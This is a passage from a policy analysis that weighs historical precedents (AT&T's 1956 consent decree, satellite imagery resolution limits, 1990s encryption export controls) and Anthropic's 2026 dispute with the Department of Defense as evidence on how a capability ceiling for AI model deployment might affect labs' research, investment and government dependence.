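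Grajek and Röller considered a tightening of the rules about as large as the average in western Europe between 1997 and 2002. They estimated that in the long run it reduced the former monopolies' infrastructure by 47% and increased their competitors' by 96%. The former monopolies were much larger, so the net loss across the European Union was €16.4bn, or almost 23% of all infrastructure.

These percentages are inaccurate because the study treats changes in logarithms as percentage changes, which is nearly right only for small changes. The exact conversion gives a loss of about 37% for the former monopolies and a gain of about 160% for the competitors. With the study's other steps unchanged, the net loss shrinks to roughly €3bn, or about 5% of the infrastructure. On these figures, the rules mostly changed who built networks and only slightly reduced how much the industry built.

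Even the smaller figure is uncertain. The effect on the former monopolies is statistically significant, but the margin of error puts their initial loss anywhere between about 4% and 60%. The statistical evidence for an effect on competitors is weaker. A government's politics might also affect telephone investment in other ways, such as through taxes or privatisation. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's former monopoly, initiated and supported the research, as Grajek and Röller acknowledged in a 2011 presentation.

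Other research is mixed. Grajek and Röller cite a study by Chang, Koski and Majumdar which found that low access prices encouraged the former monopolies to invest. Later studies of how quickly customers took up broadband also have conflicting results on whether sharing rules helped. There is therefore no good reason to assume that a rule which lowers one company's return reduces investment across the industry.

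### Launches, networks and research

Regulation most clearly affected launches, but it also affected spending on networks. Companies could not operate a cellular network without a licence, so the licensing delay postponed almost all construction of these networks. Sharing rules left companies free to build, and in Europe much of the investment appears to have moved from the former monopolies to their competitors. Individual competitors still invested less under stricter rules, according to Grajek and Röller, who took this as a sign that these companies were renting more of their infrastructure.

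There is much less evidence that basic research fell. AT&T had invented cellular telephones before the long delay, and the European study measured physical assets, not research. Pakes expected sharing rules to do less damage where independent equipment makers did the inventing, because those makers could set their own prices. He also noted that Hausman's totals leave out inventions that nobody developed because earlier delays had made them look unprofitable. Prieger's results suggest that this kind of loss may occur, at least in the late stage of turning existing technology into a service.

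A deployment ceiling would be less likely to stop construction than the FCC's delay was, because a lab can use idle data centres for research, whereas a cellular network earns nothing without subscribers. But frontier labs do most of their own research, so they lack the protection that Pakes attributed to independent equipment makers.

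## AT&T under the 1956 consent decree

By the time the FCC was delaying cellular service, AT&T had long been under a wider restriction. In January 1956, the company agreed to a court settlement, called a consent decree, that kept it out of almost every business except regulated communications. The decree left its research arm, Bell Telephone Laboratories, free to keep inventing. Bell Labs had already produced the transistor and the solar cell, and was arguably the most innovative industrial laboratory in the world. For the next quarter of a century, it could develop products that AT&T could not sell to the public.

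### The settlement and its exception for government

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. The system's local telephone companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric. In 1949, the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and to split Western Electric into three competing companies.

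According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), the Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs and lobbied against breaking up AT&T. The attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954, AT&T offered to license its patents to anyone who asked, and the secretary of defense wrote in support that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The final decree broadly followed AT&T's offer. AT&T's shares rose relative to those of other large companies in early 1954, around the time its managers met the attorney general, and hardly moved in response to the decree itself, so investors apparently thought AT&T had done well. A restriction that a company helps to design will probably hurt it less than one imposed by a regulator, so the decree is a mild test of how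 a laboratory responds to losing markets.

The decree's main terms required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and its later ones at reasonable royalties, and barred it from "any business other than the furnishing of common carrier communications services". A common carrier transmits messages for the general public, in this case at prices subject to public regulation.

*Western Electric and the Bell System* (Iardella, 1964), a handbook for the company's managers, prints the full text of the decree. The ban on other businesses exempted "furnishing services or facilities for the plaintiff or any agency thereof". The plaintiff was the United States, so AT&T could supply any part of the federal government. Another clause let Western Electric engage in any business for the government, and a third let both companies manufacture equipment for government contractors and subcontractors.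 None of these clauses mentions defence or limits the type of product, the quantity or the price. They do not cover state or foreign governments.

The decree did not forbid research in any field, and it set terms for licensing the inventions AT&T would go on to patent. AT&T could therefore still earn a little from an invention it could not sell. Before the decree, it had charged other companies 1–6% of the sales price of products that used its patents.

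AT&T's immediate loss was small. It had to sell Westrex, which made sound equipment for films and had sales of $16m in 1955, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting. That was about 0.3% of AT&T's revenue. It also had to give up private communications systems whose prices were not regulated. The larger loss was access to future markets, above all in computers and electronic components. The decree therefore tested whether a company would continue research after losing the chance to enter new markets, rather than after losing much of its income.

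### Staff, spending and patents

Telephone subscribers paid for most of Bell Labs' civilian work. According to Iardella, the local companies gave AT&T 1% of their revenue in return for research and other central services. AT&T paid for basic research, and Western Electric paid for the design of new equipment. Bell Labs charged both only its costs. Under rate-of-return regulation, AT&T could recover research spending from customers who had no other supplier.

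The table shows the size of Bell Labs before and after the decree, using the figures that Watzinger and colleagues collected. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Year | AT&T operating revenue | Bell Labs staff | Staff per $1m of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $3.2bn | 6,000 | 1.9 |
| 1955 | $5.3bn | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| 1960 | $7.3bn | 12,000 | 1.6 |
| 1965 | $11bn | 15,000 | 1.4 |

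Bell Labs kept growing after the decree, but more slowly. Its staff increased by two-thirds in the five years before the decree and by a fifth in the five years after it. Staff grew in line with revenue until 1955 and more slowly than revenue afterwards. The decree may have contributed to this slowdown, but military work during the Korean War may have inflated the earlier growth. Salaries also rose over the period, so the same share of revenue would have paid for fewer people.

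Figures for research spending are less informative. AT&T's annual reports put it at a steady 0.5% of revenue from 1949 to 1960. In 1960, that would have been about $37m, or $3,000 for each person at Bell Labs. This is too little to run a laboratory with thousands of scientists and engineers, so the figure probably leaves out much of what Western Electric and the government paid. The whole Bell System spent 2–3% of revenue on research between 1966 and 1982, but there is no matching figure from before the decree.

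Watzinger and colleagues built a "synthetic Bell" to judge whether AT&T invented less than it would have without the decree. They calculated AT&T's share of American patents in each technology in 1946–48 and assumed that, without the decree, its patenting would have grown as fast as that of other established companies in the same fields. AT&T's actual number of patents was slightly lower on average than this estimate. General Electric's patents grew much faster than AT&T's, so the result depends on which companies AT&T is compared with. Still, there is no sign in the patent or staff numbers that AT&T made deep cuts in research.

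Watzinger and colleagues conclude that AT&T delayed its pending patent applications until after the decree, because it had to license patents issued earlier for free but could earn royalties on later ones. From early 1955, when AT&T could foresee these terms, its pending applications became less likely than similar ones from other companies to turn into patents.

### Research for the network

The decree had a clearer effect on what AT&T invented. Before 1956, more than half of its patents were for technologies outside telecommunications, partly because of wartime work and partly because Bell Labs did so much basic science. Afterwards, a growing share of its new patents were for telephone equipment. AT&T also built less on the inventions it now had to give away. Watzinger and colleagues found that its new patents cited its old ones less often, and their estimates imply about a third fewer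 such citations than expected without the decree.

Inventions for the network could be very valuable to AT&T even if it never sold them separately. Iardella describes a system that doubled the capacity of the first two transatlantic cables by using the short silences in one telephone conversation to carry parts of another. The transistor came out of semiconductor research, and Bell Labs' engineers then designed telephone systems around it. In 1964, Bell Labs announced a new centre in Illinois for about 1,200 people, to develop electronic telephone exchanges.

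This resembles an AI lab's internal use of a model because the inventor profits without selling the invention. But AT&T's customers benefited directly, through cheaper or better calls. An AI lab that uses a restricted model to write software or run experiments passes the benefit on only if the work leads to a product it may release.

Bell Labs also continued basic research, but by 1964 its research departments employed only about 12% of its technical staff, while development departments employed about 70%. The handbook does not give these shares for the years before 1956, so it cannot show whether the decree moved people from research to development.

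### Military work

The government exception protected a large business that AT&T already had. During the Second World War, Bell Labs worked on around a thousand military projects, including radar and machines for encoding messages. The Bell System later ran Sandia National Laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In March 1955, ten months before the decree, the US Army asked Bell Labs for an 18-month study of defences against future air threats, including intercontinental missiles, according to a project history by Bell Laboratories (1975). The study led to two decades of work on missile defence. Western Electric held the main contract, and Bell Labs was responsible for nearly all the research and development.

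By 1964, Western Electric's handbook listed the company's two major goals as improving the Bell System's communications and supporting the government's defence and space activities. Bell Labs had a military research centre at Whippany, New Jersey, and its projects included the Nike missiles and underwater sound systems.

Much of this work began before 1956, so it is poor evidence that the decree pushed AT&T towards the government. The Cold War would have created demand for missile defence anyway. The staff figures do not separate military from telephone work, so they cannot show whether the military share rose after the decree. The case does show that a company can keep a large laboratory busy with government projects while a court bars it from most commercial markets. Whether AI labs could do the same depends on how much governments want to buy.

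### Unix, which AT&T used but would not sell

AT&T's treatment of Unix is closer to what an AI lab might do with a restricted model. Unix is an operating system, the basic software that runs a computer's other programs. Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote it at Bell Labs around 1970, mainly for their own use. Its early users included the company's patent department, which needed to edit licences. According to *Dueling UNIXes and the UNIX Wars* (Salus, 2015), AT&T classed Unix as a "telecommunications support tool".

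Universities began asking for copies of Unix in the early 1970s. Cole, an early user, recalls in the memoir *Unix* that an academic institution paid only $150 for the tape and received the full source code, which let programmers study and change the software. AT&T gave no support, so users helped one another, exchanged improvements and started a newsletter that led to a lasting association of Unix users.

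Cole believes that the decree obliged AT&T to license Unix. Wilson, who managed AT&T's software sales, disagrees in *The Business Evolution of the Unix System* (1985), writing that the decree did not address software, so AT&T had no duty to license it and was free to sell it. The decree's text only partly supports Wilson. It required AT&T to license its patents and to give licensees drawings and specifications of telephone equipment, and it did not mention software. But it also barred AT&T from any business other than regulated communications, so AT&T would probably have had to argue that selling software was "incidental" to its telephone service, an exception the decree allowed.

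AT&T chose not to find out exactly what the decree allowed. According to Wilson, few people in the company wanted to ask a question that might reopen it. AT&T licensed Unix but said at every opportunity that it did not intend to make a business of it. It offered the software as is and required payment in advance. The decree therefore restrained AT&T even where its meaning was unclear. A lab unsure whether a ceiling covers a new type of model might be just as cautious, particularly if asking the regulator could lead to a stricter rule.

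Companies began requesting Unix in 1974, and AT&T charged them market-based prices. For years, the versions they received lagged well behind those used inside the Bell System. This was a small gap between internal and public versions, although Wilson does not say whether it came from the decree or from a lack of interest in outside customers. The federal government was AT&T's largest outside customer for Unix. In the early 1980s, partly to meet its needs, Western Electric prepared a more commercial version and set up a support organisation for government users.

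AT&T moved quickly once the restriction was ending. In August 1982, the *Modification of Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1982) changed the decree as part of a settlement that would break up the Bell System. In January 1983, AT&T launched a version of Unix with training and technical support. A new sales group cut a backlog of more than 200 licence requests to a handful within six months. AT&T had a product ready when the market opened because it had kept developing Unix for its own use. A lab that kept improving its models under a ceiling could similarly release a much stronger one soon after the ceiling was lifted, leaving the public little time to adjust.

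AT&T became less open as Unix became more valuable. Salus's *The Daemon, The GNU and the Penguin* describes how AT&T banned universities from teaching the source code when it released Version 7. Many universities stopped teaching Unix and taught only theory. An AI lab would know from the start that its best model was valuable, so it would have less reason to share it freely than AT&T first had with Unix.

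### How other companies used AT&T's inventions

The decree made 7,820 of AT&T's patents free to use, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Their 2017 working paper gives the details.

Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on invention by how often other companies' new patents cited AT&T's old ones. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, even if they are free to use. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, the researchers matched 4,533 AT&T patents with about 70,000 others from the same year and technology that had received the same number of citations before 1949. Both groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, AT&T's patents each received 0.135 citations a year, 17% more than the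 0.115 expected without the decree.

Small, young companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the increase in citations of AT&T's patents. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with 6% for other companies. Citations by former Bell Labs employees and their collaborators fell slightly, so this group did not cause the rise.

Outside telecommunications, the decree gave companies free licences to AT&T's patents and also assured them that AT&T would not become a competitor, which makes the two effects hard to separate. General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA help because, like ITT, they already had rights to the patents. The free licences gave them little, but they too gained from AT&T's absence. Their citations did not rise, which suggests that access to the patents mattered more than protection from AT&T, at least for large companies.

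Citations are an imperfect measure because once the patents were free, companies could admit to using them without having to pay, so some of the extra citations may reflect greater openness. Watzinger and colleagues also counted all new patents in narrow technology categories. In those where AT&T had to license at least one patent, other companies' applications rose by about 25% compared with similar categories. But this increase began in 1953, the year before AT&T offered to license its patents, so the decree probably did not cause all of it.

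Follow-on invention did not increase in telecommunications, where the government had wanted to help competitors. Competitors could now use AT&T's patents, but the patents were of little use to rivals who had few customers. AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A deployment ceiling would not normally make a lab share its inventions, and would probably lead it to share less. The growth in invention outside telecommunications is therefore evidence for compulsory licensing rather than for restricting what a company may sell. Also, AT&T's competitors could sell products based on its inventions to anyone, whereas a ceiling on every lab would stop all of them from releasing models above it to the public.

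Another difference is that the decree let AT&T put its most advanced technology into its main business, the telephone network, whereas a capability ceiling freezes how capable a lab's public products may be. The Justice Department argued that the decree prevented AT&T from selling telephones and data services under a new form of regulation. Judge Biunno (1981), in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*, rejected this, observing that if the decree had frozen Western Electric's products as they were in 1956, the company could not have made electronic exchanges or optical fibre.

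The most important difference between AT&T and a lab like Anthropic is income. The Bell System spent 2–3% of its revenue on research. Based on Downing's estimate of how Anthropic divides its compute, Anthropic spent more than a third of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing power for research, not counting researchers' pay. Anthropic's customers can also leave, which AT&T's could not. AT&T's steady research after 1956 is therefore weak evidence that an AI lab could also keep its research steady. A large technology company that funds AI research from its other businesses is closer to AT&T's position.

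A government could try to reproduce AT&T's security by protecting labs under a ceiling from competition. AT&T's monopoly paid for an exceptional laboratory, but it probably also discouraged other companies from inventing, and protecting the labs could have the same effect. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that American telecommunications patenting rose by 19% after the break-up in 1984. Companies unconnected with AT&T drove the increase. The Bell System's successors patented less than before, although they produced as many top inventions.

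## Commercial satellite images, sharper for the government than for the public

American satellite companies are a better test than AT&T of whether government demand can replace a market closed by regulation. For years they could sell their sharpest images to US agencies but not to ordinary customers. Unlike an AI lab, the companies themselves had little use for the images they could not sell to the public.

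### A limit measured in centimetres

An American company needs a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Department of Commerce, to operate a private imaging satellite. NOAA used to cap the resolution of the images that companies could sell. Resolution here means the width of ground that one pixel covers, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A 4.5-metre car is nine pixels long at 50 cm and more than 14 at 31 cm.

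The government has steadily relaxed its limits since companies first considered commercial imaging satellites in the 1980s, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *DigitalGlobe Wins Permission To Sell Higher Resolution Imagery*. By 2013 the limit was 50 cm, which Spatial Source's *US relaxes limit on satellite resolution* (2014) attributes to concerns about privacy and security. That year DigitalGlobe, one of the main American companies, asked to sell images at 25 cm.

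In June 2014, the Department of Commerce agreed to relax the limit in two steps. DigitalGlobe could immediately sell the best images from its existing satellites, at about 40 cm. Six months after its next satellite, WorldView-3, began work, it could sell black-and-white images at up to 25 cm and colour images at up to 1 metre. WorldView-3's best resolution was 31 cm, so the new limit let the company sell all its images at full resolution. Under the old limit, the difference between DigitalGlobe's best images and those it could sell to the public would have grown from 9 cm to 19 cm.

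### Building for one large customer

Despite the 50 cm limit, companies built satellites that could take sharper images. Two of DigitalGlobe's five satellites already could, according to Via Satellite's *US Department of Commerce Eases Restrictions for DigitalGlobe Imagery Offering* (2014). Ordinary customers could buy only coarser versions of the companies' best images, much as an AI lab might sell a small model distilled from one it cannot release.

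Government contracts helped pay for the next generation of satellites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) supplies maps and images to the US military and intelligence services. In August 2010, it announced contracts worth $3.5bn for DigitalGlobe and $3.8bn for its rival GeoEye over ten years, if the agency used all its options (NGA, 2010). DigitalGlobe was to supply images from WorldView-3, and GeoEye from a new satellite, GeoEye-2. Trajectory Magazine's *At a Crossroads* reports that the companies designed both satellites to meet NGA's requirements and used the contracts to raise more than $1bn from investors. NGA also agreed to pay $181m towards the cost of GeoEye-2, according to Connectivity Business.

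So the companies had already committed to satellites that could exceed the limit on the sharpness of publicly sold images before DigitalGlobe asked NOAA to change it. They may also have expected the limit to loosen, as it had before, so government demand was probably not their only reason to build the satellites.

The arrangement made GeoEye dependent on one customer, the US government. NGA's EnhancedView programme provided about 41% of GeoEye's revenue in 2011, according to Satellite Today's *GeoEye Mulls Survival Options After Losing NGA EnhancedView Contract* (2012). GeoEye reported that the US government as a whole provided 66% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2012.

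### When the agency cut a contract

Investors treated EnhancedView as a ten-year commitment, but NGA could decide each year whether to continue. As defence budgets tightened, the government proposed cuts. A manager at ITT Exelis, which made imaging systems for both companies, complained in The Space Review that the government had asked industry to share the risk and then proposed cuts "six months into a ten-year program".

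On 22 June 2012, NGA (2012) told GeoEye in a letter that it would not take up the next yearly option because it was short of funds. It renewed DigitalGlobe's contract unchanged. NGA offered GeoEye $39.75m for three months of images, then $13.25m a month for nine months if money became available. SpaceNews calculated that this came to $159m for the year, $9m more than GeoEye had expected. But three-quarters of the money was now uncertain. On 31 October, NGA cancelled the arrangement. From December it bought no more images from GeoEye, though it kept buying some other services. Three months of the lost payments equalled 46% of the $87.1m quarterly revenue GeoEye had just reported, according to TalkSatellite (2012).

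Earlier in 2012, GeoEye had tried to take over DigitalGlobe, but the cut left DigitalGlobe in the stronger position. The two merged in January 2013 under DigitalGlobe's name. *GeoEye Expects Near-term Resolution on EnhancedView Cuts* (2012) reports that the combined company planned to operate three high-resolution satellites, instead of the four or five the two would have operated separately.

The GeoEye-2 satellite was supposed to be in orbit by late 2012, but after GeoEye and DigitalGlobe merged, the company stored it as a spare. In May 2014, company officials said that a looser resolution limit could enlarge the market enough to justify an earlier launch, according to Spaceflight Now. DigitalGlobe launched the satellite in 2016 as WorldView-4. The limit may have contributed to the delay, but losing the NGA contract probably mattered more, since the merged company had two similar satellites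 and NGA was paying for only one set of images. Reuters put the extra sales from the 2014 change at up to $400m, in a report reprinted in *北米連携センター定期報告*, a bulletin of the Japanese research institute NICT.

An AI lab would face the same mismatch if it signed long contracts for computing power to serve a government, because Congress usually sets agencies' budgets one year at a time.

### How foreign images raised the limit

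American limits on images of Israel are the most direct example of how foreign competition can loosen a ceiling. A US law, the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, allows American companies to sell images of Israel no sharper than those readily available from foreign companies. In July 2020, the Department of Commerce found that foreign companies consistently offered images at a resolution of 0.4 metres, so it changed the American limit from 2 metres to 0.4, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *New Limits on Satellite Imaging of Israel*. By then the old limit was costing American companies sales, while buyers could get sharper images from foreign companies.

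NOAA's new licensing rules, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), applied similar reasoning to the whole industry that year. They sort satellite systems by who else can produce comparable images. A system that foreign companies can match gets the fewest conditions, and one that only other American companies can match gets a few more. A system that nobody else can match may face temporary restrictions, which generally expire within three years. The rules also ended most limits on resolution and barred the government from adding conditions after it had issued a licence, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*. The bar on new conditions matters because, as Pindyck argued, unpredictable policy gives companies a reason to postpone investment.

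A similar rule for AI would let a lab release a model once foreign developers offered something comparable. The American public would wait for foreign developers to catch up, which would take about six months if their models were six months behind. But the lab furthest ahead would wait longest, which would reduce its reward for leading. Regulators would also find it harder to compare models than satellite images, because no single measure like centimetres per pixel can capture everything a model can do.

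### What governments buy from AI labs

Governments already buy versions of AI models that the public cannot. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used separate models called Claude Gov. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Claude Gov models work.

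Claude Gov differs from the commercial model mainly in what users may do with it. Its terms allow analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful requests and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov only records a risk score for each request, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the requests. Anthropic also cannot change the model or switch it off once it is installed. To update it, Anthropic must supply a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test before use.

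These differences affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial model in 2025 and found that it refused some of its requests. But nothing in the court's description suggests that Claude Gov was more capable than the public models of its time. Claude Gov is therefore evidence that labs will adapt models for a government, not that a government will pay for a more capable generation. Agencies' access to Claude Mythos in spring 2026, when the public could not buy it, is closer to what a deployment ceiling would produce.

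The known contracts are small. In July 2025, the Department of Defense gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200m, or $25m a quarter. That was about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15% in the third quarter of 2026, when $25m would have paid for about five and a half hours of the company's computing power. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same maximum in summer 2025. Together, the four agreements are worth at most $400m a year, roughly two days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

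These figures understate the government's importance because they leave out secret contracts and agencies' use of models through other suppliers, such as the defence software company Palantir. Even so, the government would have to buy far more to make up for a ceiling. If a ceiling removed 30% of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate, replacing it would take about $20bn a year. That is 200 times the yearly maximum of Anthropic's defence agreement and 28 times the average yearly value of the two EnhancedView contracts. A US defence budget of around $1tn could cover that for one lab, but several labs would need similar support.

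### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the department began negotiating wider use of Claude. The department wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in mass surveillance.

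On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept the department's terms within three days. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the department's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The department formally applied the label in early March and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

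#### The two sides' accounts

The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a conflict. He said Anthropic had suggested that the department call it for permission to make exceptions to its restrictions. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) identifies the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of essential AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military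 uses.

Anthropic replied that it had no technical means of interfering. Its restrictions existed only in the contract, and it could not see how the department used Claude. Before the ban, it had told the department that it did not object to Claude's use in the operation. It also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for its public statements about AI safety.

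#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against its speech. The government had largely abandoned its claim about secret access to Claude and conceded that the technology was no riskier than other AI models. The day after the department finalised the label, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

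The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. The law in that case is broader. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that it covers anyone who may manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever their motive. Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off, but it shaped each new version's behaviour through training, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

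The different laws explain much, but not all, of the disagreement. The judges also drew different conclusions about whether Anthropic's speech had led to its punishment, although they were reviewing separate decisions.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the label upheld in Washington still keeps Anthropic out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects its work with most other agencies.

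#### What a single buyer can demand

Anthropic stood to lose far more than its $200m agreement. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because many of its private customers also work for the military. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. A loss of $3bn would have been about 9% of the $33.3bn that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year.

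Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters despite the dispute. But Lin had blocked the wider ban from late March, so this growth does not show that the ban would have been harmless. When it refused a stay in April, the D.C. Circuit called the danger to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".

Anthropic could afford to refuse partly because almost all of its revenue came from ordinary customers. GeoEye could not so easily absorb the loss of NGA's business. A deployment ceiling would make a lab more dependent on the government, as GeoEye was, particularly for its best models, which it could sell to few other buyers. If the government both decided when a model could go on public sale and was the main buyer until then, it would also have more power over the lab than NGA had over GeoEye, because it could offer earlier release in return for the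 contract terms it wanted.

A lab has some bargaining power if the government needs its models. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his department gave itself months to replace it. But he also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A ceiling on every lab would increase this competition, since they would all want the same customer.

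Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. A lab that relied on government sales would find it harder to refuse uses it considered unsafe. If the work was secret, the public might never learn what the lab had agreed to.

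## Encryption export controls in the 1990s and the move abroad

Foreign competition also gradually weakened an American limit on encryption exports. For most of the 1990s, American companies could sell strong encryption at home but only weaker versions to most foreign customers. Some arranged for engineers in other countries to develop the strong versions, so the case helps show when a ceiling on sales pushes development abroad.

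### A ceiling measured in bits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and its length in bits determines how many keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996), a study of American policy, describes how a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer. That computer could have tried every 40-bit key in about 15 days, but it would have needed about 2,750 years to try every 56-bit key, and 128-bit keys were far beyond any computer.

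American law classed most encryption products as munitions, so companies needed the State Department's permission to export them. In 1992, the government agreed with software publishers that companies could export mass-market programs with 40-bit keys after a single review. The Council's committee found no technical analysis behind the number 40 and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could obtain stronger encryption, and American companies' foreign subsidiaries usually could too.

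According to the National Research Council, the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which would make foreign communications harder for American intelligence agencies to read. The other was to let the government learn about new products, which companies had to submit for review.

Like a deployment ceiling, the export rule set a capability threshold for sales and left development legal. But it divided customers by country, so companies could still sell products of any strength at home. American information technology companies made about half of their sales abroad.

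### How the limit weakened products at home

The obvious response to the export controls was to make a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else, as Netscape did with its web browser. The boxed version sold in American shops supported 128-bit keys, but the version on Netscape's website had to be weaker because foreigners could download it. Most Americans chose the download because it was more convenient, so they got the weaker encryption too.

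Other companies sold one weak product everywhere. Microsoft shipped a version of its Windows NT operating system worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the Council expected that many would not bother. Marketing and supporting two versions of a program cost much more than writing the second one, and few American customers wanted strong encryption enough to pay for it.

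Unpredictable licensing decisions made companies more cautious than the rules required. The reasons for refusing a licence were sometimes secret, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which reviewed the products, would not promise to approve a product before it was built. One company removed all encryption from a product, including features for checking users' identities that it could have exported freely. The Council thought small companies were the most likely to leave encryption out, since they had no lawyers to explain the rules.

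An AI lab could limit its models by country more cheaply because it runs them on its own servers and can check where requests come from, although users can disguise their location.

### Sun in Russia and RSA in Australia

Since the rule applied to exports from the United States, a company could try to avoid it by selling encryption made abroad. In May 1997, the computer maker Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell software from Elvis+, a Moscow company founded by former Soviet space scientists and 10% owned by Sun. The software supported 128-bit keys and used a method that Sun had published two years earlier. Distributors outside the United States would ship it to foreign customers. CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997) described the plan as an attempt to get around the export rules.

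The Commerce Department, which had taken over most encryption controls from the State Department, began a review, mainly to determine whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, which would have brought the software under American rules. *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the NSA also asked for the software's source code. Steptoe thought the government might argue that publishing the method had been an export, but doubted that the argument would survive a constitutional challenge.

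Sun's encryption product was due in August 1997, but the government's review was still holding it up in March 1998 (Clark, 1998, *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System*). Lawyers had told Sun that it did not need permission. Sun waited anyway, saying it wanted to be a "good citizen", and it was also a major supplier to the US government. Meanwhile, the Sun executive behind the plan resigned to start a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+. They intended to hire much of the Elvis+ software team, who knew how to build the product.

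RSA Data Security, a leading American encryption company, had already announced that it would fund work by Chinese government scientists. It went further by setting up a foreign subsidiary, with a development centre that opened in Brisbane, Australia, in January 1999 after months of talks with the Commerce Department. RSA hired two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free program for encrypting web traffic, and based its new product on their work. The subsidiary could sell encryption with keys of any length without special licences. In return, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley*, its products could not contain RSA's American technology, and RSA's American employees could not work on them.

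According to Tech Monitor, RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said that moving production abroad was the only way to compete worldwide with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies. Several years after the United States relaxed its export controls, RSA still developed most of its encryption toolkits in Australia, according to Computerworld's *Brisbane lab meets RSA's global market*. Lifting a ceiling may therefore not bring back all the work that left because of it.

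RSA kept its laboratory in the United States, but the Commerce Department's conditions forced it to build a second one with foreign staff and foreign software. This was practical because two programmers had already written much of the software RSA needed and made it freely available.

### The growth of foreign suppliers

Foreign companies could enter the market without an American partner. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a survey led from George Washington University, counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey had found in December 1997. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. The survey also identified 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products to be about as good as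 American ones on average.

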